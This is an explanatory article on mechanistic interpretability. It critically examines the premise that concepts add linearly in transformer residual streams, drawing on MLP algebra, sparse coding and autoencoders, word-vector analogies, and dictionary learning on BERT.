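# Linear addition of concepts in the transformer residual stream as a premise for finding features

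## The premise and the arithmetic of a transformer layer

A transformer language model turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer revises that vector, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from these internal calculations. As units of explanation, many of them look for directions in the vector space, one for each property of the text, such as being in French or mentioning a weekday. Methods that search for such directions without labelled examples usually assume that the vector for a text with several properties is the sum of one vector per property.

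Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, make the assumption explicit. They propose a way to find features in a model's MLP layers, the layers that process each token's vector on its own, and they motivate it with a short chain of reasoning. An MLP layer's output is a linear combination of underlying features, and a specific set of neurons forms each feature, so inputs that express similar concepts activate similar neurons. For support they cite a 2021 paper by Yun and colleagues as evidence that concepts add in the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token. The chain contains four claims:

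- (a) The output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum of the columns of the layer's second matrix, one column per neuron.
- (b) A small stock of reusable features, each with its own set of neurons, can take the place of the single neurons in that sum.
- (c) In the residual stream, the vector for several concepts together is the sum of one vector per concept.
- (d) Inputs that express similar concepts therefore activate similar neurons.

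Claim (a) follows from algebra and holds for any network with the right architecture. The other three depend on what training produces, so each can be false even though (a) is true.

### The sum inside one MLP layer

Every layer of a transformer adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. The path that carries the old vector past a layer unchanged is called a skip connection. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and later layers use what earlier layers have left in it. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model stores for each entry of its vocabulary. It then passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, followed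 by an MLP layer. A final matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Let h be the vector that enters. The first matrix, K, has one row kᵢ for each neuron, and multiplying K by h gives each neuron a single number, the dot product kᵢ · h, which is large when h points the same way as kᵢ. The nonlinear function σ then acts on each number separately. The simplest choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the activation of neuron i:

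aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · h)

The second matrix, V, has one column vᵢ for each neuron. A matrix times a vector is by definition the sum of the matrix's columns, each multiplied by the matching entry of the vector, so

MLP(h) = V a = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

A layer with three neurons and a two-dimensional stream illustrates this. Let h = (1, 2), with k₁ = (1, 0), k₂ = (0, 1) and k₃ = (1, −1). The dot products are 1, 2 and −1, so the activations after ReLU are 1, 2 and 0. If the columns are v₁ = (2, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (5, 5), the layer's output is 1·(2, 0) + 2·(0, 1) + 0·(5, 5) = (2, 2). Adding this to h changes the stream to (3, 4). The third neuron has the longest column but contributes nothing because its activation is 0.

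Many real layers also have biases, which Shafran and colleagues leave out for brevity. These are constants added before σ, where they shift each neuron's threshold, and after V, where they add one fixed vector to the output. In many modern models the MLP is also gated, so each neuron has two rows in the first stage, gᵢ and uᵢ, and its activation is σ(gᵢ · h)(uᵢ · h). Gating changes how aᵢ is computed and lets activations take large negative values as well as positive ones, but it leaves the sum over columns unchanged.

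The derivation does not depend on training. If K and V are filled with random numbers, the output is still exactly a weighted sum of V's columns. The identity is therefore no evidence that the columns, or groups of them, stand for anything.

### From neurons to features

Most neurons don't stand for a single concept, so the sum over columns is not yet a sum over concepts. For example, one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built small artificial networks to find out why unrelated concepts end up in a single neuron. Claim (b) addresses this problem by using the feature as the unit instead of the neuron. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one property of the input.

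Suppose there is a stock of vectors z₁, z₂ and so on, each a recipe that lists how strongly every neuron takes part, and suppose that the activations on any input come close to a weighted sum of these recipes, a ≈ Σⱼ yⱼzⱼ. Multiplying both sides by V gives

MLP(h) ≈ Σⱼ yⱼfⱼ, with fⱼ = V zⱼ

where fⱼ is the direction that recipe j adds to the stream. Shafran and colleagues look for the recipes with semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, which lets the entries of a recipe have either sign but requires the weights yⱼ to be zero or more.

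A stock of recipes always exists if it can be any size. With one recipe per neuron (or two, to cover both signs), the new sum is the same as the old one, and with one recipe per text in the data set, the fit is perfect but useless. Claim (b) has content because it also requires the stock to be small, each recipe to involve few neurons, and the same recipes to recur on texts that a reader would group together. A trained model could fail to meet any of these requirements.

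The general problem is called dictionary learning: given many activation vectors, find a set of directions, usually more of them than the space has dimensions, such that each vector is close to a weighted sum of a few. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) presents it as an inverse problem, since both the directions and the weights are unknown at the start. Classical sparse coding optimises the weights afresh for every vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) puts a small network in place of that search. An encoder computes the weights s for a vector x in one pass, and a decoder multiplies them by the directions, which are the columns of its matrix D:

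s = ReLU(E x + b),  x̂ = D s + c

Training adjusts E, D, b and c so that the rebuilt vector x̂ is close to x while most entries of s are zero. The single pass takes little compute, but it may miss the best sparse set of weights. Successful training also does not show that the learned dictionary is the only correct one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns against treating an SAE's directions as the unique set of features.

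SAEs have so many directions because researchers expect a model to represent far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so a reading of one picks up a little of the others. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) calls this interference and notes that the model must be robust to it. The crowded arrangement of directions is called superposition, but the word is also used in another sense. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, at one point use "superposition principle" to mean that a vector is a linear combination of others. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates the two ideas by using "composition" for independent features that combine to describe one object and "superposition" for overlap. He says the two compete, because features can share dimensions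 with little interference only if they seldom occur together.

A good fit alone is limited evidence for claim (b). In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of a wide range of sizes, whose weights they had randomised in several ways. In many settings, these SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well as SAEs from trained models did, and scored about as well on automatic tests of how explainable the directions are. This does not refute (b), but average scores of this sort cannot establish it without a random network for comparison.

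Claim (c), which extends from one layer's output to the whole stream, is part of the linear representation hypothesis. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah tries to identify which part of that hypothesis matters. The definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* combined two ideas: that each feature is a single line in the space, and that features behave linearly. He keeps the second, with two conditions. Features that occur together combine by addition, and a feature that is present more strongly has a proportionally longer vector. A feature that fills several dimensions can still meet both conditions. If they fail, he writes, "it's back to the drawing board", because questions such as how to interpret a model's weights would be open again. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) objects that even if the sum is correct, the account is incomplete until we know how networks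 represent relations between the things summed.

Claim (c) does not follow from (b). Dictionary learning always returns a sum because it fits a sum to each vector. But the terms are whatever features fit best, and one of them may be active only when a text is both French and legal. The weight on a plain "French" feature may also shrink when the text is legal. In both cases, a short sum of features describes every vector well, even though the vector for French legal text is not the French vector plus the legal one.

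Claim (d) could be false even if concepts add perfectly in the stream. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, so different patterns of activation can produce the same output. Given the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a layer can add (1, 1) to the stream by activating the first two neurons or by activating only the last. Two texts about one concept could therefore receive the same vector from entirely different neurons. Only the stipulation in (b) that each feature has its own specific set of neurons rules this out. Evidence about the stream, such as that of Yun and colleagues, bears on (c) but does not settle (d).

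### What the skip connections guarantee

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. In this respect it has what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call "a deeply linear structure". But this does not by itself establish claim (c), that the concepts in the stream add.

John Hewitt disputes that step in an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. The stream is linear in the layers' contributions, each with weight 1, but this is not enough for uses such as predicting the effect of steering, which means adding a vector v to the stream at some layer in order to change the model's output. The stream further on does not equal its old value plus v, or plus some simple function of v, because every later layer receives a different input and returns a different output. The change passes through the function σ, the normalisation that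 rescales vectors between layers, and attention to other tokens. Hewitt attributes the failure mainly to σ and the normalisation.

The three-neuron layer above shows the effect of σ. Without steering, the stream after the layer is (3, 4). Adding (1, 0) to the input makes it (6, 4), a change of (3, 0). Adding (2, 0) instead makes it (14, 9), a change of (11, 5), whereas a linear layer would have doubled the first change to (6, 0). The larger addition pushes the third neuron, which was inactive before, above its threshold, so the sum now includes that neuron's long column.

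Hewitt also points out that even a network without skip connections can express its current vector as a weighted sum of all its layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the latest layer and 0 on the rest. This makes the appeal to skip connections look even weaker, because if such a sum were enough to make a network deeply linear, every network would be deeply linear.

He also questions claim (a) in its plain form. Some models normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, which makes the output nonlinear even in the activations, because the divisor depends on all of them. This objection is correct but less damaging than it sounds, because the output is still a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, with each weight aᵢ multiplied by a common factor that depends on the whole layer. The identity holds as derived in models where the layer adds V a directly.

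Elhage, Nanda and colleagues use the structure they describe to see how much a later layer picks up from an earlier one. They multiply the earlier layer's output matrix by the later layer's input matrix, setting normalisation aside as a rescaling. Hewitt accepts that the final scores are linear in the last layer's vector, so one can also ask what each layer contributes to them directly. These calculations leave out how the layers respond to one another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures this effect in a group of eleven attention heads (parallel units within attention layers) that help a model finish a sentence with the right one of two names. Three are the primary heads and the others are backups. Switching off the three changed the model's margin for the right name by only 0.28, because the backups remained available. Switching off all eleven changed it by 1.30, almost twice the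 0.67 obtained by summing the effects of removing each head alone. So although the heads' outputs add exactly in the stream, the effects of removing them do not. The effects were approximately additive for a random set of heads of the same size, so the discrepancy depends on which heads one removes.

The architecture therefore makes concept additivity plausible but does not guarantee it. Hewitt grants that adding vectors to the stream changes high-level behaviour in the intended way to some extent, and he suspects that skip connections make functions with this property easier for gradient descent to learn. He is criticising the appeal to architecture, and he expressly sets the linear representation hypothesis aside. On this view, a given model may or may not have learned concept additivity in training, and one has to measure whether it did.

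### The interaction term

The measurement takes four inputs: one with both concepts A and B, one with only A, one with only B, and one with neither. Write x with the matching subscript for the vector that each produces at a chosen layer. The interaction term is

I = x(AB) − x(A) − x(B) + x(neither)

Anything that all four inputs share, such as the token's position or the rest of the sentence, is added twice and subtracted twice, so it cancels if its contribution is the same each time. If A and B each add a fixed vector, those cancel too, and I is zero. A nonzero I is the part of x(AB) that no sum of an A-vector and a B-vector can account for.

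Olah discusses several ways in which a handful of neurons could represent coloured shapes, with examples taken from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, and two of them show what the term does. Let A be "red", with blue as its absence, and B be "circle", with square as its absence. In a compositional code there is one neuron each for red, blue, circle and square. A red circle is then (1, 0, 1, 0), a red square (1, 0, 0, 1), a blue circle (0, 1, 1, 0) and a blue square (0, 1, 0, 1), and

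I = (1, 0, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (0, 0, 0, 0)

Colour and shape add. In a local code there are again four neurons, but each stands for one combination: red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square. Now

I = (1, 0, 0, 0) − (0, 1, 0, 0) − (0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, −1, −1, 1)

This vector has length 2, twice the length of any of the four it came from. Olah points out that a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the neurons, would easily find "red" in the local code by adding the two neurons for red things, although the code has no feature for red. A probe's success therefore doesn't prove that concepts add. The interaction term distinguishes a code in which they add from one in which they don't.

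Skip connections add each layer's output to the stream, and I is built from sums and differences, so the stream's interaction term equals the embedding's plus the interaction term of each layer's output. Concepts that add before a layer therefore still add after it only if the interaction term of that layer's output is zero. A single neuron with activation 1 on red circles and 0 on the other three inputs adds its column v to only one of the four vectors, which changes the interaction term by exactly v.

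Comparing the size of I across layers and models requires a relative measure. A common choice is to average the vectors for each combination and compute the share of the variance among these averages that a sum of one part per factor fails to explain. This share is 0 for the compositional code above and one third for the local code, where colour alone and shape alone each explain another third. More generally, when every combination has its own unrelated vector of equal length, the expected share is the interaction's degrees of freedom divided by the total degrees of freedom.

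Yan and colleagues applied this measure to small transformers that they trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Two of their tasks used the same architecture, with six layers and a stream of 128 dimensions. In one, each sequence came from repeated rolls of one of three biased dice. In the other it came from one of three Markov chains, tables that give the probability of each next symbol for each current symbol. The two factors are the hidden task (which die or which table) and the current token (one of six), and the interaction shares at the end of a long sequence were these:

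| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Markov chains | <0.001 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.125 | 0.420 | 0.512 |

With three tasks and six tokens, the share would be 10/17, or about 0.59, if every pair had its own unrelated vector. The share stays near zero in every layer on the dice, but comes close to 0.59 in the last layer on the Markov chains, even though the model has skip connections. This is probably because the next roll of a die does not depend on the current one, so the model never needs to combine task and token. In a Markov chain, the task and the token jointly pick out the row of a table that the last layers need to predict the next symbol. Yan and colleagues describe what develops in those layers as task-specific encodings of the token. In a third experiment, on linear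 regression with a 16-layer model, the share rose more gradually, from under 0.001 in layer 4 to 0.117 in layer 14.

These are toy models on toy data, and the numbers do not carry over to large language models. But the results show that a transformer can keep two factors additive in its early layers but not in later ones, so anyone reporting that two concepts add has to name the layer they measured.

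## Word vectors and BERT activations written as sums of factors

Shafran and colleagues support concept additivity by citing work on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. That work builds on studies of word vectors, where researchers first noticed that meanings seem to add. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word and is the same in every sentence. The residual stream also starts from stored vectors like these, which the layers then change according to context.

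### King, man, woman, queen

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, dropped the nonlinear hidden layer of earlier language models to train word vectors on billions of words. In their skip-gram method, a simple classifier uses one word's vector to predict the words up to ten positions away in the text. Training adjusts the vectors to improve these predictions, without any labels for gender, royalty or grammar. Even so, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector closest to that of "queen".

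This is a claim about the interaction term. Let A be "royal" and B be "female". Queen has both properties, king only the first, woman only the second and man neither, so

I = queen − king − woman + man

where each word stands for its vector. The analogy is exact if I is zero. It never is exactly zero in practice, so the test accepts "queen" if it is the nearest word to king − man + woman by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

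Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,869 semantic questions of this form (capitals, currencies, family members) and 10,675 syntactic ones (plurals, comparatives, past tenses), and counted only the exact expected word as correct. Skip-gram vectors with 640 dimensions got 55% of the semantic and 59% of the syntactic questions right. A random guess from the 82,000-word vocabulary would almost never be right. But the search excluded the three words in the question, as the paper notes in parentheses.

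Much of the accuracy depends on excluding the question's own words from the possible answers. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, allowed those words, accuracy on the same test set fell from 0.74 to 0.21. They were studying social bias. The programs that produced the well-known result that man is to doctor as woman is to nurse could not have returned "doctor" a second time. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, had already tested analogies of the form a is to a* as b is to b* (for example, man is to woman as king is to queen) without the exclusion. The nearest word to a* − a + b was b itself in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%.

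The search adds the offset a* − a to b. The resulting point's distance from b is the length of the offset, and its distance from the right answer b* is the length of b* − b − a* + a, which is the interaction term I. If every word vector has length 1, as is common in this test, the nearest word by cosine is also the nearest by distance, so b ranks above b* exactly when the interaction term is longer than the offset. On that assumption, Linzen's figure means that in at least 93% of the questions the interaction term was longer than the offset that was meant to represent the relation.

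*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) splits the score into separate terms and reaches a compatible diagnosis. It attributes the problem to the offsets of the two pairs not being similar enough for the arithmetic, and rules out the explanation that the offsets are merely short. For two offsets of equal length, the correct word ranks above b only if the angle between the offsets is under 60 degrees, a cosine above 0.5. Offsets can miss that threshold and still be much more similar than chance, since two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06 in magnitude.

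Defenders of the exclusion usually argue that a person solving the analogy would also rule out the words in the question. Linzen agrees, but argues that building this rule into the solver makes its success poor evidence about the geometry of the space. He also tested the rule without the offset. On one set of vectors, the standard method scored 0.60 overall, while returning the nearest neighbour of b and ignoring the other pair scored about 0.24. For plurals, this shortcut scored 0.70, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it scored 0.45, because a noun's plural is usually close to its singular.

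Reversing the questions exposed the same weakness. The offset from Chicago to Illinois is the offset from Illinois to Chicago with its sign changed, so a consistent offset should work equally well both ways. On reversal, accuracy dropped from 0.69 to 0.17 for American cities and states, and from 0.90 to 0.53 for common capitals. Many cities share a state, so their offsets could hardly be identical, but this doesn't explain the drop for capitals, which each have one country. The standard method did beat every offset-free baseline in every category, so the offsets carry some information, but they are far from the constant vectors that exact addition requires. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) repeats the objection that accuracy falls as the words in the question become less similar to one another.

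*Analogies Explained* (2019) derives the gap between king − man + woman and queen from word statistics, as a sum of three errors. One measures how much the pairs "man, queen" and "king, woman" differ in the surrounding words they predict. The other two measure statistical dependence between the words within each pair. In the plotted example, the total is smaller for "queen" than for other words, but it isn't zero. On this account, approximate addition results from how words occur together in text, and its accuracy can vary between analogies.

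### An ambiguous word as an average of its senses

Words with several meanings involve a different kind of sum. "Tie" can be an item of clothing, a drawn match or an act of fastening, yet it gets a single vector. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argue that this vector is a weighted sum of the vectors the senses would get if someone labelled every occurrence of the word by sense and trained on the labelled text.

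They derive this from a simplified model of how text comes about. For each window of n words, the model draws a topic vector c from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. It then picks every word in the window independently, with probability

Pr[w | c] = exp(c · v_w) / Z_c

so words whose vectors point towards the topic are likely. Z_c makes the probabilities sum to one. A further assumption is that Z_c depends on c almost only through its length, as Z exp(‖c‖²) for some constant Z. Real text violates the independence assumption in every sentence, since grammar constrains which word can follow which.

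Under these assumptions the expected topic given one word w is a fixed matrix times v_w, namely (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹v_w, where I is here the identity matrix. The expected topic given a whole window is another fixed matrix times the sum of the window's word vectors. Averaging the second expectation over all windows that contain w must give the first. Rearranged, this means that

v_w ≈ A × (average vector of the words around w)

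with the same matrix A for every word. The result about senses follows in one step. If sense 1 occurs f₁ times and sense 2 occurs f₂ times, then a fraction f₁/(f₁ + f₂) of the windows come from sense 1, and since averaging and multiplying by A are both linear,

v_w ≈ [f₁/(f₁ + f₂)] v₁ + [f₂/(f₁ + f₂)] v₂

The first prediction is that one matrix A works for all words. To test it, Arora and colleagues fitted A on two thirds of the vocabulary and applied it to the remaining third. The predicted vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96 with the real ones, compared with about 0.58 for the averaged contexts without A.

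To test the formula for senses, they made artificial ambiguous words by taking pairs of unrelated words and replacing every occurrence of either word with one new token. They trained a vector for each new token and used the original vectors of the two words as the known sense vectors. With ten such pairs, the trained vector had a cosine of about 0.9 with the predicted sum, and a relative squared error of around 0.3. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the cosine was still above 0.7.

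For real ambiguous words, a vector for each sense was built from the definitions and example sentences in WordNet, a lexical database. The cosine between a word's vector and the nearest point in the space spanned by its sense vectors was 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the training method. For a random vector in 300 dimensions and a space spanned by three others, it would be about 0.1. A weighted sum of the sense vectors is therefore a reasonable approximation of the word's vector, but it leaves a sizeable remainder.

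Nobody has labelled the senses of every word, so Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to look for a set of directions shared across words, a step that became a model for later research on transformers. They wrote each 300-dimensional word vector as a sum of at most five out of about 2,000 "atoms of discourse", plus an error term. For "tie", the words nearest to the five atoms were about clothes (trousers, blouse), league results, goalless matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The last is a mistake, which they say is common for the final atom or two. Allowing more atoms per word mostly adds noise. The atoms were fairly stable when they reran the algorithm from different random starting points, with a large fraction of those in one run having a very close match in another.

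These sums differ from those in claim (c). The senses of "tie" are alternatives, and their vectors add because one vector has to represent every occurrence of the word and ends up near the average of those occurrences. Concept additivity concerns properties that hold at the same time, as when a passage is both French and legal. The proof by Arora and colleagues would still hold for two senses that never occur together, and their artificial words had senses of this kind. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect that the vector for a single occurrence with two properties is the sum of two vectors.

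### One dictionary for all the layers of BERT

A transformer produces a new vector for each word in each context, so it does not have to average a word's senses into one vector. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, still applied the word-vector method to transformers. They start with an earlier decomposition of the word vector for "apple" into 0.09 "dessert", 0.11 "organism", 0.16 "fruit", 0.22 "mobile&IT" and an unnamed remainder of 0.42, labelled "other". They hypothesised that a vector in context is also a sparse sum of elementary parts, which they call transformer factors.

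They used BERT base, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 dimensions. Google trained BERT to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, whereas the models in most later interpretability research predict the next word from the text before it. Yun and colleagues collected the vectors after every layer and assumed that each has the form

x = Φα + ε, with α ≥ 0

Φ is a matrix with one factor per column. The entries of α are the factors' activations, which are nonnegative and mostly zero, and ε is an error term modeled as small Gaussian noise. All layers share one Φ, so one can follow a factor through the network.

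Both Φ and α are unknown, so the procedure alternates between them. With Φ held fixed, it finds for each vector the α ≥ 0 that minimises

½‖x − Φα‖² + λ Σⱼ αⱼ

The first term penalises a poor fit and the second penalises activation, which drives most entries to zero. Yun and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.03 to 3 and settled on 0.27. They solved for the activations with up to 1,000 steps of an algorithm called FISTA, then held the activations fixed and took one step to improve Φ. In that step, they limited each column to length 1 and gave frequent words such as "the" less weight so that they would not dominate. Each of the two problems is convex, so it has no false minima, but the joint problem is not, so different starting points can lead to different dictionaries. They repeated the cycle 200,000 times on batches of 200 vectors, which took about two days on one graphics card.

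The paper says that the number of factors m is "typically" larger than 768, but neither its main text nor its appendix on the optimisation gives the number used. Its online viewer offers 532 factors, fewer than the vectors' 768 dimensions, so the dictionary was not overcomplete unless the viewer shows only part of it.

Yun and colleagues locate a factor in the network by giving it an importance score at each layer, which is the average of its 1,000 largest activations there. The scores change smoothly with depth. Factors that peak in early layers usually stand for one sense of one word, while those that peak after layer 6 respond to patterns across a phrase or a longer passage. Yun and colleagues take the smoothness to mean that a feature, once learned, stays in the stream and fades gradually as others are added. Skip connections alone would produce some smoothness, because they make the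 vectors in neighbouring layers similar.

They also use the skip connections to motivate the additive form, writing that a block's output is the sum of all modifications so far. Hewitt's objection that a sum over layers is not a sum over concepts applies directly here. In BERT even the sum over layers is inexact, because the model normalises the running total after each addition, so every later layer rescales what the earlier ones contributed.

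### What the factors respond to

Factor 30 is the example measured in most detail. In layer 0, before any processing of context, it activates most strongly on the word "left" in all its senses. By layer 4, its strongest activations are only on "left" as a verb meaning "departed". Yun and colleagues checked this on the Brown corpus, where human annotators have labeled each word's part of speech. In layer 0, the factor's average activation was the same for "left" as a verb and for other uses. The averages differed in layer 2, and in layer 4 a single activation threshold separated the two groups almost completely.

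A logistic regression on that one number identified the verb with an F1 score of 96.5, where F1 combines the share of hits that are correct with the share of cases found. A version of BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech scored 96.3, and an older tagger 94.1. Yun and colleagues call it "quite fascinating" that one factor outperforms classifiers trained with labels, though the logistic regression also needs labels to set its threshold, and it handles only one word while the taggers handle all words. Its 0.2-point lead over the fine-tuned BERT is reported without error bars and is best read as a tie. The comparison does show that BERT has resolved the ambiguity by layer 4 and that one direction carries nearly all of the distinction.

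Factor 30 doesn't establish additivity. Its top 1,000 activations are all on "left" in one sense, so it is a direction for the word and its sense together. An additive code could instead have one vector for the word "left", whatever its sense, and another for being a verb, shared with other verbs.

For patterns that span a phrase, Yun and colleagues took the 200 strongest activations of a factor in a layer and counted how many matched a description of the pattern. These are some of the percentages:

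| Factor and pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13: a measurement converted in parentheses | 0 | 0 | 64.5 | 95.5 |
| 42: something unfortunate happened | 94.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 86: consecutive years naming a football season | 0 | 100 | 85.0 | 95.5 |
| 184: an institution with its abbreviation | 0 | 15.5 | 39.0 | 63.0 |
| 195: a list of nouns | 8.0 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
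| 225: a US city followed by its state | 51.5 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 77.5 |

Several patterns are absent from layer 4 and dominant a few layers later, which is good evidence that the network builds them up. In the earlier layers, the factor for converted measurements responds to numbers and parentheses, which are parts of the later pattern. But the percentages describe only the strongest activations, so they can't be used to determine how often the pattern occurs without activating the factor, or what activates the factor moderately.

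The factors also fit their descriptions more loosely than the percentages suggest. The appendix labels factor 24 "male name", yet its top examples in layer 10 include a mushroom species and a dinosaur. Factor 99 is labeled "past tense", but its listed examples are all about someone rating or reviewing something, or a company releasing a work. Factor 33 is described as the noun "light", but one of its three showcased examples is a light-brown Volkswagen, which the published version of the paper calls "a rare exception". In that version, Yun and colleagues also acknowledge that their choice of factors to display could be biased, and they offer the viewer as a remedy.

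The nearest thing to an experiment is a set of edited sentences for factor 35, which they describe as detecting consecutive adjectives. The original comes from a review that calls an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". The activations are from layer 8:

| Sentence | Activation of factor 35 |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
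| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| A new sentence praising a book with three adjectives | 7.9 |
| Three of the first four adjectives deleted | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives ("natural, smooth, rock, electronic") | 6.2 |
| Three of the first four adjectives replaced by an unknown-word marker | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

Yun and colleagues conclude that the closer a text is to the pattern, the higher the activation. The numbers are hard to reconcile with the label, because a full list of neutral adjectives follows the pattern more closely than a shortened list but has a lower activation (6.2 against 7.8). The factor seems to respond both to strings of adjectives and to the opinionated language of reviews, which supply most of its top examples.

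These two properties are well suited to testing addition. The test needs four sentences, and the table already has three: a long opinionated list (9.5), a long neutral one (6.2) and a short opinionated one (7.8). If length and opinion contributed independently, a short neutral list should score about 6.2 + 7.8 − 9.5 = 4.5, but Yun and colleagues did not include one. A better test would use the full 768-dimensional vectors, because sparse coding computes the activations from them by a nonlinear procedure that could hide additivity or make it appear where there is none.

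For patterns over longer stretches, they used LIME, which masks random words in a text and fits a linear model that predicts a factor's activation from which words remain. The model gives each word a weight. For factor 322, which responds to the opening of a biography, the name, date of birth, family relation and career all have high weights. Factor 297 responds to repetition, for example when a song's title appears twice. A weight per word describes this factor poorly, because each copy matters only if the other is present. BERT computes the repetition from a combination of words and gives the result its own direction.

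### Why the fit does not test the premise

The paper's additive equation is a modelling assumption, and sparse coding can fit a sum of factors to any set of vectors. The fit is evidence for the assumption only if the error and the number of active factors are both small compared with what the same procedure achieves on vectors without the supposed structure. Yun and colleagues report neither number in the main text or the account of the optimisation, so a reader can't tell how much of a BERT vector the factors reproduce. They assume that the error term ε is small noise but don't show it.

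The paper's experiments also measure no interaction term, and they change only the input text, not the activations. An intervention would add a factor's direction to BERT's vectors, or remove it, and check whether the model's predictions change as the factor's description implies. Without that test, a factor may track a property that later layers don't read from that direction. As evidence for claim (c), the paper shows that BERT contains directions that track the meaning of a word or phrase in context. Such directions are expected if the premise is true, but a model with a separate direction for each combination of concepts would also have them.

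Yun and colleagues offer dictionary learning as a visualisation tool to supplement classifiers, which can only find properties a researcher has thought of in advance. They succeed in that aim, since they found a factor for converted measurements, which nobody would have trained a classifier to detect. Later papers read the work more strongly, citing it as having established how concepts combine.

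### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Two years later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea with far more data. They trained sparse autoencoders on eight billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, compared with Yun and colleagues' 40 million vectors (200,000 batches of 200). The autoencoders' dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) decomposes MLP activations, so it bears more on claim (b), that a stock of features can replace the neurons, than on the residual stream. As evidence for meaningful directions in general, it cites the vector arithmetic of Mikolov and colleagues, among other things.

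They had first tried to train models whose neurons would be interpretable without a dictionary, by allowing only a few neurons to be active at a time. A simple example shows why this failed. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and guesses among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, even though no directions overlap.

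They preferred an autoencoder to the classical algorithms because autoencoders scale to large data sets and because iterative methods may be "too strong", since they can recover features from an activation vector that the network itself cannot extract. Finding the sparsest exact solution is in general intractable, and a network certainly isn't solving that problem inside a layer. An MLP layer has only one matrix multiplication and one nonlinearity, as does an autoencoder's encoder. FISTA, by contrast, ran for up to 1,000 steps on every BERT vector, so it may recover some transformer factors that BERT's own layers cannot.

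Bricken and colleagues also give three criteria for a useful decomposition. It should be possible to describe when each feature is active, on varied data and not only on the top examples. Changing a feature's value should affect later layers in ways that fit this description. The features together should account for a significant part of what the layer does, measured by the model's prediction loss. The autoencoder's training ignores downstream effects, so these effects can serve as an independent check on the features. The evidence on BERT addresses only the first criterion, and mostly with top examples. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic on whether a model is composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", although they think the recurrence of similar features in different models favours the former.

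They say they have found no single satisfactory measure of how well an autoencoder works. Many researchers have used automatic interpretability scores for this purpose. One language model writes an explanation of a feature from examples, a second uses the explanation to predict the feature's activations, and the score measures how well the predictions match the real activations. The post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reports that features from dictionary learning scored higher than every baseline tested, both in the residual stream and in an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. Its author takes this as further evidence that networks spread features over many neurons.

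### Random networks, random seeds and unexplained error

Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders often scored about as well on randomised transformers as on trained ones, which limits how much such scores can prove. One plausible reason is that a random transformer still receives real text. Its skip connections carry each token's embedding forward, so vectors for the same word stay close together, and an autoencoder can find an easily explained direction for "left" even if the model has learned nothing about the word.

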